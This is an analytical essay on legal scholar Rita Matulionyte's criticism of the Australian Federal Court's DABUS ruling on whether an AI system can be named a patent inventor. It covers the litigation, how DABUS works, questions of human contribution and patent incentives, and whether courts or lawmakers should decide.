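# Rita Matulionyte on AI as inventor and the Australian DABUS litigation

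## The DABUS patent application and Matulionyte's response

In *AI as an inventor* (2022), the legal scholar Rita Matulionyte argued that the Federal Court of Australia was wrong to hold, in July 2021, that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can be an inventor under Australian patent law. She argued that even the most sophisticated AI systems do not invent autonomously, because humans contribute significantly to the system that produces the result. She also found the discussion of whether AI-generated inventions need patents misplaced and not comprehensive enough, and argued that the court had overreached in applying the Patents Act 1990. She recommended that a policy-making body, rather than the courts, decide the question with the involvement of all interested stakeholders.

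(An AI-generated invention, in this debate, is one that an AI system supposedly produced without any human who qualifies as its inventor. If a person devises something and uses an AI system as a tool along the way, the invention is AI-assisted, and that person is the inventor.)

Matulionyte criticised the Federal Court of Australia's ruling in *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2021), which concerned a patent application by Stephen Thaler, an American AI developer. Thaler had named his neural-network system DABUS, short for "device for the autonomous bootstrapping of unified sentience", as the sole inventor. Justice Beach, sitting alone, found in Thaler's favour. No other court had ruled that way. Five judges of the same court unanimously overturned the ruling on 13 April 2022, according to Mondaq's *Australian appeal court denies AI inventor status*.

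### Inventors, applicants and owners

A patent is a legal right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. In exchange, the applicant must publish a description of how the invention works. The patent normally lasts 20 years, after which anyone may copy the technology. To be patented, an invention must be new and useful, and it must involve an inventive step, which means roughly that it would not have been obvious to someone skilled in the field.

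Patent law distinguishes the inventor, who devises the invention, from the applicant, who applies for the patent, and the owner, or patentee, who holds it. A person working alone may be all three, but an engineer who devises a new valve at work is usually only the inventor, and the employer applies for the patent and owns it. The Artificial Inventor Project, the campaign behind Thaler's applications, relies on the fact that most inventors do not own the patents on their inventions and that corporations own most patents.

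Under the Patents Act, any "person" may apply for a patent, and the word includes companies as well as human beings. The Act does not define "inventor". An earlier appeal decision had described the inventor as the person who makes or devises the process or product, but that case did not concern machines.

Section 15(1) of the Act then lists four categories of people who may receive a patent. The first is the inventor, and the second is someone who would be entitled to have the patent assigned to them once it exists. The third is someone who "derives title" to the invention, which means obtaining the right to it from the inventor or from a person in the second category. The fourth is the legal representative of a deceased person from any of the first three categories.

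### The application and the refusal

Thaler began in 2018 by filing two applications with the UK Intellectual Property Office. He chose that office because it can make a preliminary check of an invention's substance before it considers formalities such as inventorship. Both applications passed, according to the Artificial Inventor Project, and he added DABUS as the inventor only afterwards. On 17 September 2019 he combined the two in one international application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets an applicant use a single filing to seek patents in many countries, each of which decides for itself whether to grant one. The application eventually went to 18 jurisdictions.

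The application covers a container and a light. The container, which could hold drinks, for example, has a wall with a fractal profile of pits and bulges. A pit on one face of the wall is a bulge on the other, so several containers can lock together. The shape also improves grip and heat transfer. The light flashes in a broken train of pulses at about four hertz. Thaler calls it a "neural flame", and it is meant to serve as a beacon that stands out from anything else competing for attention.

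Ryan Abbott, a professor of law and health sciences at the University of Surrey, leads the project. In *Progress on AI patent legal cases*, Abbott (2023) wrote that the applications list the AI as inventor to protect the patent system and "the moral rights of traditional human inventors", not to give rights to machines. There was also a practical reason, which Corner explained in *If you want a patent, it helps to be human*, a report on a webinar at which Abbott spoke. In some countries, a patent can be invalid or unenforceable if a person claims credit for an invention that is not their own.

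In *Machines can't invent, says the law, but at what cost to progress?* (Maguire, 2021), an interview for Macquarie University, Matulionyte also warned that competitors will look for any ground on which to invalidate a profitable patent, and that naming a human in place of the machine could give them one. According to the interview, Thaler had already taken that risk in 2005, when he put his own name to a vehicle speed controller that DABUS had developed.

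Regulation 3.2C(2)(aa) of Australia's Patents Regulations 1991 requires anyone who brings an international application into the country to "provide the name of the inventor". The regulations contain no express requirement of this kind for purely domestic applications, although the standard form has a space for the name. The dispute therefore arose partly because Thaler's application was international. Thaler gave the name DABUS and added that an artificial intelligence had autonomously generated the invention. The patent office can direct an applicant to correct a formal defect of this kind, and the application lapses if the applicant does not comply within two months. On 9 February 2021 the Deputy Commissioner of Patents determined that Thaler's application had lapsed.

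His reasons were more open to the idea of inventive machines than the result might suggest. He accepted that one could reasonably argue that AI machines might be capable of being inventors, and he said he had no evidence of whether the ordinary meaning of the word now covered them. What stopped him was section 15(1), because he could not find anybody to whom the patent could go:

- DABUS could not take the patent as inventor, since a machine cannot own property.
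- The law does not recognise a machine's capacity to assign property, so Thaler could not claim to be entitled to an assignment.
- Thaler could not derive title from DABUS either. Even if the owner of a machine automatically owns what it produces, the Deputy Commissioner reasoned, that ownership arises in the owner directly and does not pass from the machine.
- The provision for legal representatives of the dead plainly did not cover the owner of a machine.

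He concluded that the section was clear but incapable of "sensible operation" where the inventor was a machine, and that Thaler could not fix the application. Patent offices in the United States, Britain and Europe had already refused the parallel applications. On 9 March 2021, according to the law firm Corrs (2021), Thaler asked the Federal Court for judicial review, in which a court decides whether an official applied the law correctly.

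### The ruling of July 2021

Justice Beach, called the primary judge to distinguish him from the appeal judges, heard the case on 2 July 2021 and gave judgment on 30 July. He worked from facts the parties had agreed on. They agreed that Thaler owns the copyright in DABUS's source code and owns and operates the computer it runs on. They also agreed that DABUS is neither a natural nor a legal person, that the alleged invention is its output, and that Thaler is not the inventor.

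If the Commissioner had contested that last fact, the case might have turned on whether Thaler, who developed and ran the system, had done enough to count as the inventor himself. Matulionyte's first objection raises roughly that question, which the court never had to decide. The primary judge accepted Thaler's description of how DABUS works "for present purposes", leaving only the legal question of whether the Act lets an applicant name a machine as inventor when the machine produced the invention and no human devised it.

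He answered yes, for three reasons. First, "inventor" is an agent noun, like "computer" or "dishwasher", and agent nouns can refer to a person or a thing. Second, calling an AI system an inventor reflects reality, because many otherwise patentable inventions have no human who can sensibly be called the inventor. Third, nothing in the Act requires the opposite conclusion.

The holding was narrower than some of the publicity suggested. The primary judge held that an AI system can be an inventor but cannot apply for or own a patent, because only humans and other legal persons can do either. The judge thought the Commissioner had confused ownership with inventorship by reasoning that because only a person can own a patent, only a person can invent. Thaler, not DABUS, was the applicant and hoped to own the patent.

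The court set aside the determination that Thaler's application had lapsed and the determination that section 15(1) is inconsistent with an AI inventor. It sent the application back to the Deputy Commissioner to consider the formalities and the examination afresh in line with the judgment, and made no order as to costs. The court did not grant Thaler a patent, and whether the container and the light deserved an Australian patent on their merits remained open.

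South Africa had issued a patent naming DABUS as inventor about a week earlier, though its patent office checks only formalities, not whether an invention is new or inventive. By March 2026 the Artificial Inventor Project counted South Africa, Germany and Switzerland as successes, and listed eight jurisdictions where it had no further appeal, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The German result is only a partial victory for the idea of a machine inventor, because Germany's highest civil court held that there must be a human inventor, although this person need only have caused the invention to be made.

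### Matulionyte's writing on AI and invention

Matulionyte is an associate professor at Macquarie University's law school in Sydney, where she works on intellectual property and the regulation of AI. She has co-written commissioned reports for the European Patent Office and the governments of Australia, South Korea and Lithuania, according to a conference biography, the Australasian Association of Bioethics and Health Law's *Rita Matulionyte* (2025). In a 2020 article, published before the Australian ruling, she and the lawyer Courtney White argued that Australian law leaves AI-generated content without copyright and so reduces the incentive to use AI to make new works. Macquarie University's *Artificial intelligence and copyright ownership* summarises the article.

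In 2021, Abbott, Matulionyte and Paul Nolan, an Australian solicitor and barrister, published "A Brief Analysis of DABUS, Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Patent Law" in the journal *Intellectual Property Forum*. Blaszczyk cites it among the writings on the DABUS campaign in *Impossibility of Artificial Inventors*, a later attack on the whole idea of machine inventors. Matulionyte's collaboration with Abbott is surprising given her later position, because he was running Thaler's litigation at the time. But joint authorship is weak evidence that she supported the litigation and later changed her mind, and her own statements from the same year are more guarded.

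The interview with Maguire appeared on 10 March 2021, a month after the Deputy Commissioner's refusal and before the court had ruled. Matulionyte said that the refusals showed a need for reform, and she asked why anyone would invest in inventive AI systems if they could not protect what those systems produce. Abbott makes a similar argument. But she wanted lawmakers to make the reforms, after a serious discussion of both the risks of patenting AI-generated inventions and the problems of the current system. "Maybe this is not for courts to decide," she said. She took the same position in her 2022 article. Her emphasis on incentives seems to have shifted, since she raised the worry herself in 2021 but a year later called the discussion about the need for patents misplaced.

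Her other 2022 article, *Copyright in AI-generated works*, appeared in the journal *SCRIPTed* in February. In it, Matulionyte and Lee (2022) asked who should own the copyright in something an AI system produces. They drew their answer from the English High Court's 2020 decision on Thaler's British DABUS applications, in which Justice Smith discussed the general rule that whoever owns a fruit tree owns its fruit. They proposed that the owner of an AI system should likewise own its output by default. They argued that this rule would be simple to apply and that users who wanted a different arrangement could negotiate one.

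They read the judge generously. In a passage they quote, he raised the possibility that owning the machine is enough to transfer the right to a patent, and described that possibility as "contrary to my conclusion". In 2023 the UK Supreme Court rejected the fruit-tree argument for inventions, holding that the rule does not extend to intangible property.

In the *SCRIPTed* article, Matulionyte and Lee said they were assuming that protection for AI output was desirable so that they could ask who should own it. They described the inventor in patent law as usually the natural person who conceived the invention. The article therefore does not commit Matulionyte to accepting machine inventors, or even to protecting AI output, and it is consistent with the view that the Federal Court misread the Patents Act.

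*AI as an inventor*, her direct criticism of the ruling, appeared later in 2022 in the *Journal of Intellectual Property, Information Technology and E-Commerce Law*. In the abstract she calls the Federal Court's decision recent and does not mention the appeal, so the abstract doesn't show whether she finished the article before the reversal or what she thought of the reversal. She does not appear to have published on AI inventorship since. The recent posts on Wolters Kluwer's author page *Rita Matulionyte* deal with copyright and the regulation of AI more generally.

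## Whether an AI system can invent without human contribution

Matulionyte first objects that AI systems do not invent autonomously because humans contribute too much. This objection is more about facts than law. If she is right, there are no AI-generated inventions in the strict sense, and the primary judge made a rule about inventions that do not exist.

Matulionyte's claim has a weaker and a stronger reading. She could mean that humans steer the process by which a system arrives at a particular invention. Whether they do depends on the system and on what people did during the run. Or she could mean that building the system counts as a contribution to whatever comes out of it. People build every AI system, but it is much less clear that building one makes anybody an inventor. Matulionyte writes of contributions "to the very system that leads to the inventive output", which suggests that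 she is at least partly referring to building the system.

She seems to have reached this position during 2021. When Maguire interviewed her that March, she called the container and the light AI-generated inventions and did not question the label. After the ruling, she raised the question of whether AI is "actually capable of independent creation" in a blog post on copyright, *Australian court says that AI can be an inventor* (Matulionyte, 2021), and attributed the sceptical answer to "some commentators". In the 2022 article, she argues for that answer herself.

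### How DABUS works, on the judge's account

In the Federal Court of Australia's 2021 judgment, the primary judge first describes the predecessors of DABUS. These paired two artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. Random disturbances to one network's connections made it produce a stream of new patterns. The other network rated the patterns for novelty, usefulness or value, and adjusted the disturbances to reinforce the best patterns and weaken the rest.

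DABUS extends the idea to many networks running in parallel, each of which represents a concept in words or images. The network for "money", for instance, learned from the words "money", "currency", "bill" and "capital". In the early stages of training, people presented the system with basic concepts, and the networks linked into pairs and threes, then into longer chains. Later the system generated its own notions, and a person approved or disapproved of them. The system ran freely only after this stage.

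During the free run, random disturbances kept producing new chains of concepts. The system classed a chain as novel if it differed from those it had already encountered, and as significant if it included a "hot button", a network somebody had marked in advance as a salient outcome, such as pleasure. When a chain was both novel and significant, the system withdrew the disturbances and the chain settled into memory. A further "witness" network recorded chains containing hot buttons and could report them in words.

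The judge concluded that DABUS organises itself and can adapt to new situations without additional human input. He contrasted it with a program that generates possible solutions and then filters them. The contrast is less sharp than he suggests, since DABUS also generates combinations at random and keeps the ones that pass a check. The main difference seems to be that the combinations DABUS keeps become part of the network that produces the next ones.

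### The judge's case for machine autonomy

The judge did not accept everything Thaler claimed for DABUS. He wrote that he would call it only "semi-autonomous", although its output could in one sense be called autonomously generated. He also said he did not need to discuss what autonomy means.

He then assumed a system that sets its own goal, or at least chooses freely among the ways of reaching a goal that a human has set. He also assumed that it finds and selects its own data and has the kind of choice DABUS has among possible arrangements of its networks. He doubted that anyone could seriously call such a system just a brute-force computational tool, and thought one could at least call it semi-autonomous.

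That may be right, but the system he imagined differs from the one he had described. By his own account, people chose the concepts DABUS learned from, and somebody set the hot buttons, which are the nearest thing it has to a goal. The passage supports the idea that some possible machine could invent, but does little to show that DABUS did.

In his better argument, he asked which human would be the inventor if the inventor had to be human. He listed the programmer, the owner, the operator, the trainer and the person who provided the data, and thought that in some cases it would be none of them. His examples were a robot that learns from its surroundings in a public place and a mobile unit on Mars that works without requesting instructions from Earth. He also quoted Abbott's example of a person who asks an AI system for a phone battery with twice the usual life, supplies some public schematics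 and gets back a finished design. If recognising the design were enough to make someone its inventor, an intern who happened to see the report first might be the inventor.

Matulionyte's objection is incomplete without an answer to that question. Many people may have contributed to a system without any one of them making a large enough contribution, or the right kind, to be the inventor of what it produced.

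### What was in evidence

In *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022), the Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia noted that almost none of the primary judge's background on neural networks had been in evidence. His several pages on AI in pharmaceutical research had not been in evidence either, and neither had a long passage in which Thaler called DABUS a "paradigm shift in machine learning". The judge's description of DABUS came mainly from the agreed facts. The Commissioner had made the lack of evidence a separate ground of appeal, but the Full Court did not decide it because she had already won on the meaning of the Act.

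The gap has limited bearing on the legal question, which a court can answer on assumed facts. But the primary judge also reasoned that recognising AI inventors "reflects the reality", and that claim needed some factual support.

In *Artificial Intelligence Systems as Inventors?* (2021), Kim, Drexl and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich objected that he cited no verified example of an invention without a human inventor, and that he relied entirely on legal scholarship for his view of how autonomous AI is. They also pointed out that his pharmaceutical examples came from a report for the European Commission which assumed that fully autonomous invention by AI "does not exist, and will not exist for the foreseeable future". Matulionyte's blog post links to their statement.

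Daria Kim, the statement's first author, had already set out the underlying argument in *'AI-Generated Inventions'* (Kim, 2020). She argued that AI techniques are methods of computational problem solving and should not be mistaken for cognitive autonomy. Neural networks and evolutionary algorithms need detailed instructions that determine how the computer gets from inputs to outputs. As long as humans write those instructions, she argued, it is artificial to separate human ingenuity from the machine's. The primary judge cited this article for the difference between automation and autonomy but reached the opposite conclusion.

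### Whether a person devised the container

Under Australian law, as the Full Court stated it, an inventor is someone who materially contributes to the inventive concept that the patent specification describes and claims. The court added that a person has an entitlement to the invention if its final concept would not have come about without that person's involvement. It was discussing disputes over who had contributed to a particular invention. Taken literally outside that context, the second statement would make Thaler an inventor of everything DABUS produces, but nobody thinks that the maker of a microscope co-invents whatever its users find.

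One can apply the test to the human inputs in the primary judge's account. (This is an analysis of the facts he gave, and not an argument Matulionyte makes in her abstract.)

The training concepts were closer to the container invention than the example of "money" suggests. George and Walsh, in *Can AI invent?*, write that Thaler gave DABUS a relatively small number of basic concepts, including "container", "surface" and "fractal". They speculate that the success of fractal antennae and fractal heat exchangers might have inspired him. Supplying a list of words is not normally inventing, but if the list is short and the inventive idea is to give a container a fractal surface, whoever included "fractal" may have done a good part of the inventing. Whether Thaler did so depends largely on why he chose the word.

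The hot buttons look like a much weaker contribution, because "pleasure" is a standard for judging ideas and contains no information about the walls of bottles. Similarly, a manager who asks the design department for something customers will enjoy has not invented the resulting product.

Human approval is probably the strongest of the three. The judge placed it before the free run, which makes it sound like general training. People play a larger part in Thaler's own account, quoted by George and Walsh, in which the fractal container formed largely through learning that involved "reward signalling by a mentor". A mentor who saw promise in a half-formed idea of a fractal bottle and steered the system towards it helped to devise the bottle. The case for a human contribution is weaker if the mentor only rewarded sensible combinations in general.

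Someone also had to interpret the output, which the judge hardly discussed. For the container, DABUS produced a string of words that began "food drink in fractal bottle increase surface area making faster heat transfer" and ended in "pleasure". Thaler wrote that a mentor could understand such expressions after long experience with the system. The string covers heat transfer but not two other advantages described in the patent application, that the containers lock together and are easier to grip. Perhaps the graph that accompanied the words conveyed them. If a person worked them out instead, that person supplied part of what the application describes.

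George and Walsh, a lawyer and a computer scientist in Sydney, conclude that DABUS was more like a tool that the inventor used, or "at a stretch" a joint inventor with Thaler. Matulionyte's objection therefore looks sound for DABUS, but no court has ruled on it. The Full Court said the question of a human inventor "has not been explored in this litigation and remains undecided". The parties had agreed that Thaler was not the inventor, but the court said that whether someone is an inventor is a question of law. It therefore rejected the primary judge's premise that inventions devised by an AI system could not be patented unless DABUS could be an inventor.

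The court said that if anyone had argued the point, it might have had to consider the significance of Thaler's copyright in the source code, his ownership of the computer and his responsibility for its running costs. Those facts alone would have done little to make him the inventor under the test that Noam Shemtov described in a 2019 study for the European Patent Office. Yelland's submission to the US patent office explains that, under this test, the inventor is whoever was responsible for the "intelligent and creative conception" of the invention, and merely financial, administrative or mechanical help does not count. The patent firm Mewburn Ellis reports Shemtov's conclusion that the inventor is the human who "geared up" the system by choosing things such as the algorithm, the parameters and the input data, even if the output was somewhat unpredictable. By that standard, Thaler's work on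 the system probably makes him the inventor of the container.

### Teachers and builders

The best answer to Matulionyte is that human inventors also depend on other people. A supervisor may choose what a student reads, say which ideas look promising and pay for the laboratory, but the student who then has the idea is still its inventor. Alan Turing made a similar point in 1950, in a passage that George and Walsh quote, when replying to Ada Lovelace's remark that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine could not originate anything. He asked who could be certain that their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching".

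Abbott turned this into a definition in a submission to the US patent office, proposing that an invention is AI-generated if a natural person in the AI's circumstances would legally be the inventor. The definition is useful because it does not require a machine to be free of all human influence, a standard no person meets either. But it does not obviously help DABUS, because a mentor who chose the ingredients, rewarded the promising combinations and interpreted the result would have a fair claim to share the credit with a human student.

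The natural reply is Kim's 2020 argument that a student, unlike an AI system, does not work from detailed instructions about how to get from inputs to outputs. But the instructions for training a neural network do not contain the solutions the network will later find, and the people who write the instructions often do not know what those solutions will be. The strength of the reply depends on what such systems can do without help, and the evidence on that has changed a great deal since 2022.

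### Recent discoveries by AI systems

In October 2026 an internal version of Anthropic's AI model Claude refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that beats this limit and also counts all the satisfying assignments. The result also has a formal version in the proof-checking language Lean.

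According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the paper credits Claude with finding the core algorithm without any human intervention (*计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪*, 2026). The posted paper's text is labelled as primarily AI-generated, and human understanding of it is labelled as "some parts". It is hard to see how a person could have devised an argument that people only partly understood when it appeared.

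Anthropic describes the human role in another case in more detail. An unreleased version of Claude found a new lower bound concerning the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked the model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going".

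Neither result is an invention under patent law, because theorems and abstract algorithms are not patentable on their own. A physical product may also need testing that a model cannot do alone. Still, if a system can settle a 27-year-old conjecture unaided, it would be odd to hold that it could not think of a bottle with a bumpy surface.

If Matulionyte means that humans always steer discovery, the claim was reasonable in 2022 but is no longer true. Sumner picked a famous problem and offered encouragement, which is less than the person in Abbott's battery example did. Nobody at Anthropic did what Thaler's mentor did for the fractal container.

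If she means that humans build the system, the claim is as true of Claude as it was of DABUS, but it supports her position less in Claude's case. Thaler's list of concepts included the main ingredients of the container. The people who trained Claude made a general-purpose system, and nothing in the accounts of the 3-SAT result suggests that they gave it the idea behind the algorithm. Calling them the inventors would imply that anyone who builds a capable enough machine invents everything it later devises, including things the builder cannot follow. The primary judge's answer, "none of the above", fits the 3-SAT algorithm far better than it fitted the case before him.

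### How much a person must contribute

The United States Patent and Trademark Office has given different answers on whether the builders of an AI system can be inventors. Its guidance of February 2024 said that a person who designs, builds or trains an AI system for a specific problem, to elicit a particular solution, could be an inventor. Merely owning or overseeing a system, or having a general goal, was not enough. The guidance would have distinguished Thaler, who arguably chose concepts with products in mind, from the builders of a general-purpose model.

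In November 2025 the office withdrew this guidance and returned to the ordinary American standard of conception, which requires a person to have formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention. The office treats AI systems as instruments, comparable to laboratory equipment. If an examiner applies this standard strictly, an invention may have no inventor. For example, a person who asks an AI system for a better battery and receives a finished design had no definite idea of the battery until the system produced it, so no one would qualify as its inventor.

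German law avoids that result, but Kim (2025) argues in *The Illusory Standard of Significant Human Contribution to AI-Assisted Inventions* that Germany's highest civil court, while upholding the requirement of a sufficient human contribution in its DABUS ruling, applied it so formally that "any human would do". She warns that trivial involvement could then qualify as inventorship, especially where nobody is likely to contest the claim. On that approach, someone who typed "keep going" might qualify as an inventor. Every AI invention would then have a human inventor, much as Matulionyte's objection implies, but only because courts no longer examined what the human did.

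## Whether AI-generated inventions need patents, and who should decide

Even if an AI system can invent something unaided, that alone does not mean anyone should get a patent for the result. The primary judge found guidance on this in section 2A of the Patents Act, the object clause. Under that clause, the Act's purpose is to provide a patent system that "promotes economic wellbeing through technological innovation and the transfer and dissemination of technology", and the system balances the interests of producers, owners and users of technology and the public over time. The Deputy Commissioner had thought the clause was needed only if the Act was ambiguous, but the judge held that one should always consider it.

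### The case for patents

In the Federal Court of Australia's 2021 judgment, the judge drew on the clause and a 2016 article by Abbott to argue that recognising AI inventors promotes innovation. He reasoned that patents on machines' inventions would reward computer scientists for building inventive machines and other people for putting the output to use. Patents would also encourage disclosure, because an owner who cannot get one might keep the invention as a trade secret. He thought it undesirable, and "the antithesis of promoting innovation", to shut out a class of otherwise patentable inventions when the Act does not expressly exclude them.

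The incentive argument covers several kinds of investment, and patents on AI-generated inventions matter more for some than for others. Someone who builds an inventive machine can already earn money from the machine, so patents on its inventions would add to an existing reward. According to Maguire, Thaler had patented DABUS itself, and a company with a general-purpose model can charge for access to it.

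The need to recover money spent after the AI has produced an invention is a stronger argument for patents. An AI system might find a promising drug molecule cheaply, but the clinical trials would cost the same as if a person had found it, and without a patent a competitor could copy the drug without paying for trials. However, if AI makes inventing much cheaper, many simpler products may not need 20 years of exclusivity.

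### The phone battery under four rules

Abbott gives an example that shows what depends on the choice of inventor. A person, C, owns an AI system and asks it to design a better phone battery. The system returns its design as a written report, perhaps already formatted as a patent application.

| Rule on inventorship | Inventor of the battery | Who could get the patent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A machine can be an inventor | The AI system | C, as the system's owner |
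| The first person to recognise the invention is its inventor | Whoever first understands the report | That person, or perhaps their employer |
| Anyone who causes a machine to invent is the inventor | C | C |
| A human must have devised the battery | Nobody | Nobody |

The recognition rule gives the strangest results, because whoever understands the report first, even a visitor to C's house, could become the inventor and exclude C. Abbott pointed out that this could not happen if C had designed the battery personally, since C would then be the inventor whether or not anyone else understood it. If many people had access to the system, several might recognise the same invention at once.

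If patents require a human inventor, C can still make and sell the battery, but so can everyone else who works out how. C could instead keep the design secret. This gap in protection worried the primary judge.

Abbott also argued that it would be inefficient and unfair to reward C for recognising an invention to which C had contributed little. But under the approach that Abbott (2019) described in *The Artificial Inventor Project*, C would still get the patent as the AI's owner, and would lose only the credit for the invention. The example is therefore a good argument against the recognition rule but a much weaker one for machine inventors, because a rule that named C would protect the battery equally well.

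The first row of the table is also less simple if C rents the AI system. The judge reasoned that Thaler owned DABUS's output because he owned, programmed and operated it. With a commercial model, one company may write the software and another may own the computers, while C only types the request. A contract could settle who gets the battery, and the judge accepted that a contract could cover an AI system's invention.

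### "Misplaced and not sufficiently comprehensive"

Matulionyte considers the discussion of whether AI-generated inventions need patents "misplaced" and thinks it leaves things out, but her abstract does not list the missing costs, interests or evidence. The abstract questions whether such inventions are "possible at all", so she may mean that there is little point in debating protection for inventions that do not exist. She may also mean that a court is the wrong place for the debate.

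The judge wrote mainly about the people who build machines and own what they produce, but the Act's object clause also mentions users and the public. This suggests that a more comprehensive discussion would consider them too, though that is an inference from the Act and not an argument in Matulionyte's abstract. A patent on the battery lets C charge more for it and block rivals from selling improved versions that still use the patented design. Whether the benefits of such patents outweigh these harms depends on how many such batteries would never reach the market without patents, which the judge did not try to estimate.

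According to the Federal Court of Australia's 2022 judgment, the Commissioner submitted on appeal that there was "no evidentiary support" for the view that the judge's reading would promote innovation. She also argued that patents encourage human endeavour, so that with an AI system "there is no question of encouragement to innovate". Her first point is fair, because the judge had relied on what seemed plausible and on Abbott's article, and the case contained no findings about how firms behave when they cannot patent a machine's output. But this lack of evidence does not show that his reading would fail to promote innovation. Her second point does not address his reasoning, since he wanted to encourage the people who build and use the machines.

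The same complaint applies to the disclosure argument, which rests on what owners "might" do, but Matulionyte's earlier remarks give it some support. She gave Maguire several reasons why secrecy is a poor substitute for patents. A trade secret can last forever, she said, so competitors might never get to make a cheaper version, as they do when drug patents expire. She also said that secrecy may fail because competitors can take a product apart, and that regulators can require companies to reveal how a technology works, especially in medicine.

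Some of those points also limit what patents can add to disclosure. Anyone who buys a fractal bottle can see its shape, so Thaler could hardly have sold it and kept the shape secret. An owner can more easily hide a process that runs inside a factory, and may prefer to do so even when a patent is available. Patents add the most disclosure when an owner could keep an invention secret but would rather not rely on secrecy. How many AI-generated inventions fit that description is an empirical question.

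Disclosure also covers who or what made the invention. Matulionyte said in the same interview that earlier patents on AI inventions had named humans as the inventors. If that is common, a rule against machine inventors may lead more applicants to name a false inventor than to keep the invention secret, and fewer inventions may go unprotected than the judge feared.

In a 2021 blog post, Matulionyte also asked whether calling an AI system an author or inventor would gradually lead to giving it rights and a legal status, and thought this approach might be "too early and even dangerous". The primary judge had ruled out ownership by machines, which partly answers this concern. In any case, the objection is to naming an AI system as inventor, so it has no bearing on whether C should get a patent for the battery.

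### The fear of a flood

The judge did consider one drawback. Critics had warned that machines would generate so many inventions and patent applications that the patent system would reach a breaking point, and that the volume might discourage other innovators. He called these fears "phantoms", reasoning that only a legal person can apply for or own a patent, so a person will always have ultimate control over a computer-generated application.

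This does not resolve the worry about the number of applications. A company that controls an inventive machine can decide to file ten thousand, and applications can cause trouble for others long before a patent office decides whether to grant a patent. IP Australia's *Streamlining and simplifying IP regulation* (2026), a consultation paper from the agency that administers Australia's patents, reports about 12,700 pending patent applications whose applicants have yet to respond to an examiner, and describes the resulting clutter and uncertainty for third parties. The paper does not attribute the backlog to AI, but large numbers of machine-written applications would presumably add to it.

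The judge could have given a better reply, using a point he made elsewhere in his reasons. If the law came to assume that the skilled person in the test for an inventive step uses AI, much of what AI produces easily would be obvious and fail the test. The judge treated this as a separate question, and noted that inventions that passed the stricter test would be more likely to come from machines. The stricter test would reduce the number of patents granted, though someone would still have to examine the applications.

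It is also unclear how much the flood of patent applications depends on who may be an inventor, because people who use AI as a tool can file in bulk under their own names.

### Evidence since the ruling

Australian figures published since then show that firms with patents do well. The *Australian IP Report 2026* (2026) links registering patents and trade marks with substantially better productivity. In a letter to ministers, IP Australia (2025) wrote that small and medium-sized firms that file for new intellectual property rights are more likely than their peers to grow fast afterwards, although only 7% of small and medium-sized firms own registered rights. These are correlations, and a firm that is already doing well is more likely to have something worth registering. The figures also cover inventions of every kind, so they are weak evidence on whether a battery designed by AI needs a patent.

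One industry speaker, quoted in Managing IP's *Experts warn AI inventorship debate will only heat up*, said that patent exclusivity was the "fundamental value" of their company's business model and that losing protection for AI-generated research would affect its revenue. That is believable, but the public would not necessarily lose too, since it might get the same product at a lower price. The Australian patent blog Patentology argues that it is "far from obvious" that patents for machine-generated inventions are economically or socially desirable.

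Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm is a small piece of evidence against both the judge's arguments, because the company built the system and published a result it could not patent. But Anthropic sells access to its models and gains from showing what they can do. A firm that must recover the cost of a drug trial from sales of the drug may well behave differently.

### Courts or lawmakers

Matulionyte recommends that a policy-making body decide the inventorship question with all interested stakeholders involved, and there is a good practical case for this. The court heard from Thaler and the Commissioner, on facts they had agreed, and had to decide whether "inventor" includes a machine. Lawmakers have more options, such as protecting AI-generated inventions for a shorter time or requiring applicants to declare how they used AI. Richard Kennedy, a British patent attorney quoted in the same Managing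 IP article, thought it "worth asking if humans and AI need the same protection", but a court interpreting the Patents Act could not have created a separate kind of patent.

The weakness of the recommendation is that once Thaler challenged the refusal, the court had to decide whether it was lawful. If lawmakers then do nothing, the court's decision remains the policy.

The Full Court took much the same view of the division of labour. It warned judges against choosing a desirable policy and then treating it as the purpose of the legislation, which it thought the primary judge had apparently done. At the end of its judgment it listed questions that "require consideration", and said it appeared that someone should attend to them "with some urgency":

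- Should the law redefine "inventor" to include an AI system?
- If so, who should receive the patent? The court mentioned the owner of the machine, the developer of the software, the owner of the copyright in its source code and the person who supplies the data.
- Should the test for an inventive step still depend on what a hypothetical, uninventive skilled worker would know and think?
- What should happen to the rule that a court can revoke a patent obtained by a false suggestion or misrepresentation, if the inventor is a machine?

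The Full Court's questions overlap with Matulionyte's concerns. In her blog post, she also asked which human would own an AI system's output, and said that legal reform would need to settle this for copyright. But the court's questions are mostly about how to fit machine inventors into the patent system. The court did not separately ask whether AI-generated inventions need patents at all, a question Matulionyte thought had not been adequately discussed.

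### Australian policy work up to 2026

When the Commissioner appealed in August 2021, IP Australia said the appeal did not represent a government policy position on AI inventors, according to Managing IP's *IP Australia appeals seminal AI inventorship ruling*. On 11 November 2022 the High Court, Australia's highest court, refused to hear Thaler's further appeal. Patentology observed that this left any change to the legislature.

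In 2023 an IP Australia team spent 12 weeks studying how generative AI might affect patents, designs, trade marks and plant breeders' rights. According to IP Australia's *Generative AI and the IP system*, the team published some of its observations as "provocations", which were meant to get people with a stake in the system thinking about what could happen, not to propose changes to the law.

The agency also updated its manual for patent examiners to make clear that an application needs a human inventor. *Australia's response to WIPO Circular C.9260 Pt 1* reports this change to the patent committee of the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency. In it, the Australian Government says it continues to explore policy on AI and intellectual property, and welcomes further international discussion of inventorship aimed at standard approaches "where possible".

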